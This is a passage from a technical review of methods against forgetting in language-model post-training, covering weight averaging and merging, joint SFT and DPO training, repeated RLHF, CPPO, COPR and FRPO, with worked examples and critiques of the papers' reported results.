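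More recent work uses the average mainly as a moving reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the fixed reference policy in the KL penalty with a moving average of the policy's own weights. On maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed one trained with GRPO, both on the first attempt and when given several attempts. The gain with several attempts suggests that the policy kept more variety in its solutions.

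A reference that follows the policy lets it keep drifting, and the paper's equations show how fast. Suppose the reward pushes a weight steadily in one direction, and let f be the learning rate times β times the weight's Fisher information. The weight then settles at a constant speed equal to

(1 − η) / (1 − η + f)

times its speed without any penalty. If 1 − η and f are both 0.01, the weight moves half as fast but never stops. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper about self-play in games, cites RLHF work in which a moving-average reference improved performance or stability. Neither of those implies that the model kept its old abilities.

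### A test in which merging seemed to fail

Harmon and colleagues were much less positive about merging in 2025, concluding that it doesn't yet reliably reduce forgetting. They merged three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. Two pairs combined Qwen2.5 Instruct with a version trained on worked reasoning, either OpenThinker or OpenThinker3. The third was labelled as the Qwen2.5 base model and Qwen2.5-Coder. They tried mixtures with 20% and 80% of the earlier model, and measured forgetting question by question.

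Merging failed for OpenThinker3. Both original models scored above 63% on MMLU after correction for guessing, but the merged models scored 25% and 32%. They often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Weights between those of two good models can perform badly, and that happened here even when the earlier model made up 80% of the mixture.

The OpenThinker merges went much better than the paper's conclusion suggests. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent, again corrected for guessing.

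| Subjects | Qwen2.5 Instruct | OpenThinker | 20% Instruct | 80% Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal arts | 73.0 | 59.2 | 66.6 | 73.3 |
| Science and technology | 67.4 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| Maths | 65.3 | 72.1 | 63.1 | 70.1 |
| All categories | 66.1 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 67.3 |

With 80% of the weights from Instruct, the merged model recovered everything OpenThinker had lost in liberal arts and science and kept about 70% of its gain in maths. Forgetting measured question by question also fell, from 15.8% of liberal-arts questions in OpenThinker to 3.7% in the merged model, both relative to Instruct.

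Harmon and colleagues describe this case as a small improvement with moderate forgetting, mainly because they compare the merged model with OpenThinker. In that comparison, "forgetting" means losing answers that OpenThinker got right, including those it learned from the reasoning training, and regaining old knowledge counts as backward transfer. Both numbers matter, but only a comparison with the earlier model shows whether merging recovers lost abilities.

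The Coder results are harder to interpret. Merging produced moderate forgetting, and the model lost much of its ability in logic. But in seven of eight categories, the accuracies behind the merging tables match those reported elsewhere in the paper for Qwen2.5-Coder and its instruction-tuned version, not those for the Qwen2.5 base model. The merged models may therefore not be the pair named in the paper. Linear and spherical merging should also give almost the same weights for closely related models, but with the setting at 0.2, forgetting was 6.1% for one method and 12.3% for the other.

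### Do the findings conflict?

The two papers tested different things. Lin and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after a short RLHF stage, or DPO for the Zephyr models, and looked at average scores. The OpenThinker models had supervised training on reasoning traces, and none of the three merges was designed to test an RLHF stage. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their checkpoints were further apart than those in earlier merging studies, but they didn't measure the distance. They also note that successful merges often combine eight or more models, though Lin and colleagues got their results with two.

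How far training moves the weights would explain the pattern well. RLHF usually uses a low learning rate and trains on answers the policy already gives fairly often, so the weights before and after it should be close together. Long supervised training on another model's reasoning can move the weights much further. If this is right, averaging should work better for a single RLHF stage than for a sequence of stages. It should also work less well after a long run with a weak KL penalty than after a short one.

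Other evidence gives cautious support for averaging. In CapTrack, merging reduced both the forgetting and the gains. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2025 recipe that merged a model tuned for a particular language with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, adding reasoning while preserving the language skills. They also cite the alternative of keeping several recent checkpoints and drawing answers from each in turn. This can recover solutions that the final model has lost, without the risk of producing a merged model that doesn't work, but the developer has to store and run several models.

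Averaging needs no further training, so developers can test it directly on their own checkpoints. Testing only the two endpoints isn't enough, since both OpenThinker3 endpoints seemed to work well. Measuring the reward and the old abilities at about five values of α would show whether scores change smoothly between the two models or collapse in the middle.

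## What changes when training stages are combined or repeated?

Averaging can repair a model after one stage of training, but developers usually run several stages. An assistant may go through SFT, then preference training, then more of each as new data arrive, and each new stage can undo some of what earlier stages taught.

### SFT and preference training in sequence

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that running supervised fine-tuning and preference learning one after the other produces a worse compromise between the two than training on both together. They use DPO for the preference stage, not PPO with a learned reward.

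A model with two weights shows how SFT can undo part of earlier preference training. Suppose both weights start at zero, the preference loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and the SFT loss is w₂². Both losses are zero at (2, 0). Preference training moves the weights along the diagonal to (1, 1), and SFT then moves them to (1, 0). The SFT loss is now zero, but the preference loss has risen from 0 to 1. More SFT won't help, because w₁ doesn't affect the SFT loss. Alternating between the two losses in small steps would reach (2, 0).

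Fernando and colleagues measure the compromise with a weighted sum,

λ · DPO loss + (1 − λ) · SFT loss

where λ sets the importance of the preferences. They prove that for some datasets, sequential training stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible sum, however long each stage runs. The proof assumes a model with fixed features and a trainable output layer. It also shows only that such datasets exist, not that they are common.

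They propose two ways to train on both losses. One of them, ALRIGHT, picks a loss at random for each update, using DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise. Its average update is the same as for the weighted sum, and they prove that its gap shrinks towards zero as training continues.

MAXRIGHT updates whichever loss has more room to improve. It compares

λ · (DPO loss − best DPO loss) and (1 − λ) · (SFT loss − best SFT loss)

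and trains on the larger. Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.1 above its best value and the SFT loss is 0.3 above. The next update then uses SFT. The best values come from separate training runs. Computing both losses at every step is slow, so a cheaper version does it only every k steps and reuses old values in between. With k at 1,000, the model swung back and forth between the two goals.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with LoRA. The sequential runs divided training between SFT and DPO in the ratios 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3, and the joint methods used λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. "Mix" minimises the weighted sum directly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to one from the preference dataset.

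| Test and balance of training | Sequential | Mix | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, mostly SFT | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU, equal | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU, mostly DPO | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |
| Win rate, mostly SFT | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate, equal | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
| Win rate, mostly DPO | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |

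Both new methods, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, raised the win rate by 20 to 31 points over sequential training. On MMLU, ALRIGHT scored slightly below sequential training in the equal setting, and MAXRIGHT scored below it in the mostly-SFT setting, although Fernando and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat the baselines. In a smaller test with Pythia-1B, where SFT came after DPO, the final model was biased towards SFT even when DPO had five times as much training.

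Mixing took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama. Fernando and colleagues also object to its memory use, since it keeps the calculations for both losses in memory at once. Developers can avoid this by computing the two gradients one after the other, as in PPO-ptx.

ALRIGHT should carry over to RLHF with PPO fairly easily, and Hybrid Alignment Training already alternates the two kinds of training in larger slices. MAXRIGHT is harder to adapt because nobody knows the best achievable score under a learned reward, and a policy can exploit the reward model to score higher than any good answer would.

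### Repeated rounds of RLHF

In repeated RLHF, the prompts, the labelers' preferences, the reward model and the policy can all change between rounds. Meta faced this in 2023 with Llama 2 Chat, which it trained through five successive versions of RLHF. The early versions used rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a learned reward, and up to the third, Meta trained each version only on samples from the one before it.

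The third version was worse than earlier versions at writing lines that rhyme. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data, which is a form of replay with an imitation loss, and reported that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably. Meta noticed the loss by reading the model's output and published no figures, so the case is more a warning that forgetting can happen than a measurement of it.

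When a model loses an ability between rounds, developers can use the reward model to narrow down the cause. Suppose an earlier model wrote a poem that rhymes and the new model wrote one that doesn't. If the latest reward model scores the new poem higher, developers need to fix the reward model before training on more poetry prompts, which would otherwise make the problem worse. If it scores the old poem higher, the more likely causes are a shortage of poetry prompts or damage from training on other subjects.

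### CPPO

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, adapted PPO to a sequence of preference tasks with learned rewards. Their method keeps the policy from the previous task, and needs no archive of old prompts. It gives each sampled response two weights, one for learning and one for retention:

loss = a(y) · PPO loss + b(y) · (log π(y | x) − log π_prev(y | x))²

The second term penalises any change in how likely the response is. The weights depend on the response's probability and its reward, each compared with the average:

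| Response | Learning weight a | Retention weight b |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high reward | Raised | Raised |
| Likely, low reward | Raised | Lowered |
| Unlikely, high reward | Raised | Lowered |
| Unlikely, low reward | Lowered | Lowered |

Responses near the average keep their normal weights. The scheme preserves what the policy already does well and allows more change where likely responses earn low rewards or unlikely ones earn high rewards. Zhang and colleagues also report that CPPO learns more efficiently and steadily than PPO on a single task, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from better learning rather than retention.

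Like the ordinary KL penalty, the retention term covers only responses to the current prompts, so it may do little for unrelated abilities.

### COPR

COPR, short for continual optimal policy regularisation, stores some old data instead. It needs no PPO, and in its basic form no reward model. Two papers describe it, and both versions start in the same way:

1. Take a prompt with J responses that people have ranked from worst to best.
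2. Give the response in position j an advantage of (2j − J − 1)/J. With two responses, the worse one gets −0.5 and the better one +0.5.
3. Multiply each response's probability under the previous policy by exp(advantage/β), then rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives a target distribution, P*, over the listed responses.
4. Train the policy until its own probabilities, rescaled in the same way, match P*.
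5. Save a small share of the prompts with their responses and targets, and keep matching those targets in later tasks.

Suppose the previous policy gives answer A 80% probability and answer B 20%, and people prefer B. With β = 0.5, the target in *COPR* gives B about 65%. Once the policy reaches that target, training on the pair no longer changes it. DPO has no such target, and its loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens. Replaying a few old pairs many times could therefore drive the probabilities to extremes under DPO. *COPR* gives this as its main reason for using fixed targets.

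The target fixes only the ratio between the listed answers. The policy could match it perfectly while making both answers very unlikely, so the second version adds an SFT loss on the best response. It also adjusts the weight of each old task during training:

loss = KL(P || P*_new) + SFT loss + Σ λ_i · (KL(P || P*_i) − d_i)

all divided by 1 + Σ λ_i. P is the policy's rescaled distribution, P*_i is the stored target for old task i, and d_i is the policy's distance from that target when the new task begins. If the distance grows beyond d_i, λ_i rises and the old task counts for more. If the policy moves closer than it was at the start, λ_i falls.

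These formulas use the reverse KL, KL(P || P*), but the code printed in both papers computes the forward KL, KL(P* || P). Both are zero when P matches P* exactly, but they generally differ until then, so anyone reproducing the method should check which one they are using.

### Does COPR forget less than EWC?

Both papers trained Llama 7B on three tasks: giving helpful and harmless answers, summarizing Reddit posts, and writing positive film reviews. A separate model scored each task from 0 to 1. Forgetting is the drop from a task's best earlier score to its final score, averaged over the old tasks.

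| Method | Final average, first paper | Forgetting, first paper | Final average, second paper | Forgetting, second paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with plain weight penalty | 0.807 | 0.031 | 0.728 | 0.024 |
| SFT with EWC | 0.817 | 0.026 | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| SFT with gradient projection (AGM) | 0.824 | 0.024 | 0.740 | 0.013 |
| SFT with distillation (LwF) | 0.829 | 0.024 | 0.732 | 0.017 |
| SFT with replay and distillation (DER++) | 0.831 | 0.019 | 0.743 | 0.018 |
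| DPO with replay | 0.848 | 0.026 | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.863 | −0.006 | 0.774 | 0.029 |

COPR had the best final average in both papers, but their results on forgetting conflict. In the first *COPR* paper, the method's scores on old tasks rose slightly after later training. A variant that draws its advantages from a normal distribution averaged 0.855, with forgetting of 0.021. In the second paper, COPR's forgetting was more than twice that of EWC.

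In the second paper, EWC forgot little mostly because it had not learned much. Adding the forgetting back to the final scores gives an average peak score on the two old tasks of about 0.85 for COPR and 0.79 for EWC. COPR forgot more than EWC but still ended with higher scores on both tasks.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retention method, because the EWC model learned only from the preferred responses while COPR learned from whole rankings. DPO with replay is a fairer comparison because it also uses the rejected responses. In the second paper, it scored 0.016 lower than COPR but had slightly less forgetting, so COPR's lead there comes from learning the tasks better.

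The settings also differ, since every baseline in the first paper could replay 1% of the old data, while the preference methods in the second replayed 5%. Task order matters too. In the second paper, COPR's forgetting ranged from 0.027 to 0.049 across four orders. COPR also forgot less with 2% replay than with the default 5%, so differences of about 0.01 may be noise.

The ablations give better evidence that retention matters. Without the penalty for old tasks, COPR's average fell from 0.774 to 0.700 and forgetting rose from 0.029 to 0.054. Fixing the weights λ_i at 1 lowered the average less, to 0.761, with forgetting at 0.031. Retraining with RLHF on all the old and new data did slightly better than COPR, at about 0.786, which agrees with what Wolf and colleagues found for reward models.

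The first paper also tried to reduce the need for human rankings. The policy learned to score responses through an extra output layer, then did its own ranking of responses for a later group of subjects. It averaged 0.902 across three groups, compared with 0.897 when people supplied all the rankings. But even with human rankings, later training improved performance on the earlier subjects, so there was little forgetting to prevent. Over a longer sequence of training stages, self-made rankings could also repeat the policy's own mistakes.

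### Preferences that ought to change

The three COPR tasks don't contradict one another. A model can learn to summarise posts without changing which answers it treats as helpful. In real use, however, a developer may decide that the model should stop hedging, or should answer medical questions it used to refuse. Training then has to remove the old preference, but removing it counts as a failure under an ordinary retention score.

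Suppose a test has 100 old comparisons, and new guidelines reverse 20 of them. The old model agrees with the original label on 90, made up of 18 of the reversed comparisons and 72 of the others. Two updated models might score as follows:

| Model | Agreement with all 100 old labels | Valid labels kept (of 80) | New labels followed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 72 | 2 |
| Update that ignores the new guidelines | 90 | 72 | 2 |
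| Update that follows them fully | 72 | 72 | 20 |

The better update loses nothing that the developer wanted to keep, but it lowers the score on the old labels by 18 points, which looks like forgetting. Whenever the guidelines change, labelers should therefore mark which comparisons in the old test set are still valid. Evaluators can then measure retention on those comparisons and measure the intended change separately.

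The training data needs the same review. If a preference has since been reversed, COPR's stored targets would pull the policy back towards the old one. Its adjustable weights would make this worse, because the weight on an old target would rise as the policy moved away from it. Deleting or re-ranking those examples would solve the problem, provided somebody can find them. CPPO adapts more easily because it uses the current reward to determine what to retain. Habits that the new reward model scores low get less protection, but so do old skills that it scores low by mistake.

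Labelers can also disagree without anyone having changed their mind. If only the second round's labelers are doctors, the new comparisons may reflect a different group's taste, and treating them as a correction would overwrite a preference that some users still hold. Developers can't tell a correction from a disagreement using the comparisons alone, so they need to record who made them and under which guidelines.

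### Making RLHF harder to erase

CPPO and COPR act while the new training is under way. That is no help to a developer who releases a model and has no control over how others fine-tune it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* therefore changes the RLHF stage itself, with a method called FRPO. Ordinary RLHF maximises the policy's own reward, while FRPO maximises the lowest reward that any nearby policy could have:

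lowest average reward over all Q with KL(Q || π) ≤ ρ, minus β · KL(π || π_ref)

Q stands for the model after some later fine-tuning, and ρ limits how far that fine-tuning can move it. The worst Q within the limit shifts probability towards the responses with low rewards. The first part of the objective then becomes

−λ · log(average of exp(−r(x, y)/λ))

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. A large λ gives the ordinary average reward, and a small one puts more weight on the worst responses.

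Suppose one policy always scores 0.8, and another scores 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 its FRPO score is only 0.45, while the first policy's is still 0.8. The second policy is more fragile because a small shift towards the responses that score 0, which it already gives, would lower its average reward a lot.

FRPO modifies GRPO and needs no extra responses. If three responses to a prompt score 1, 0.5 and 0, GRPO without its usual division by the standard deviation gives them advantages of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. With λ = 0.2, FRPO's equivalents are about 0.20, 0.15 and −0.35. FRPO therefore reinforces the middle response almost as much as the best one, and acts most strongly to make the worst one less likely.

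The first test of FRPO was on safety and used Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. A moderation classifier and a language model judge scored responses to the harmful prompts, and a learned reward model scored responses to the harmless ones for helpfulness. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or school maths. Afterwards, the models trained with FRPO still refused more harmful requests than those trained with GRPO, and they learned the new task just as well. On GSM8K, the Mistral model's score rose from 48.7 to 56.2 with FRPO and from 48.4 to 55.5 with GRPO.

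In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths with a verifiable reward, then used SFT to train it on 25,000 programming examples. Scores are in per cent.

| Maths training | MATH500 before code training | MATH500 after | MBPP+ (programming) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
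| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

At λ = 2, FRPO reduced the loss in maths from about 31 points to 8.5, with almost no reduction in programming performance. The size of this improvement is slightly puzzling because the reward was almost binary (right or wrong). With a purely binary reward, FRPO would favour the same answers as GRPO on every prompt and change only how much each prompt counts. At λ = 2, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time would count only about 1.5 times as much as one that it solves 10% of the time. The researchers repeated the code training three times, but repeating the maths training would show whether the gain is reliable. The dip at λ = 0.5 suggests that individual runs vary.

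The theory also gives a rule for choosing λ: divide the standard deviation of the reward by √(2ρ). For the safety models, this gave a range of 0.09 to 0.35, and 0.2 worked well. However, the researchers put the KL per token into a formula derived for whole responses. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 4 nats, which would give a λ of about 0.02. The rule may still be a useful starting point, but its agreement with the value that worked doesn't confirm the theory.

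FRPO doesn't replace later remedies, since mixing the model's own new answers to 5% of the safety prompts into maths fine-tuning preserved safety better than FRPO alone. Making refusals last can also conflict with protecting older abilities. In the safety runs, refusals lasted better with a weaker KL penalty, but a weaker penalty also lets the policy move further from the model before RLHF. A policy whose preferences survive accidental damage might also be harder to correct deliberately, though the experiments didn't test this.

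### One reinforcement learning stage after another

The FRPO researchers also followed safety training with a second stage of reinforcement learning, using GRPO and a learned reward for helpfulness on 15,000 prompts. All the models became less safe. As training rewarded detail, their answers grew longer, and those to harmful requests became more detailed too. A smaller λ in the first stage preserved more safety but made the models somewhat less helpful. FRPO therefore let the researchers change the balance between safety and helpfulness, but unlike in the maths experiment, it didn't avoid the trade-off.

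Here the two stages rewarded partly opposite behaviour, since a detailed answer scores well in one and can score badly in the other. Stages that don't conflict seem to cause less forgetting. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, from late 2025, were trained with RLHF first, then in separate stages for instruction following, maths, programming and software engineering, mostly with verifiable rewards. NVIDIA reports that the later stages rarely lowered the scores from earlier ones, and sometimes raised them. These are related skills, though, and a model can practise careful reasoning in all of them. On the less similar tasks of the MRCL benchmark, GRPO without a KL penalty led to considerably more forgetting.
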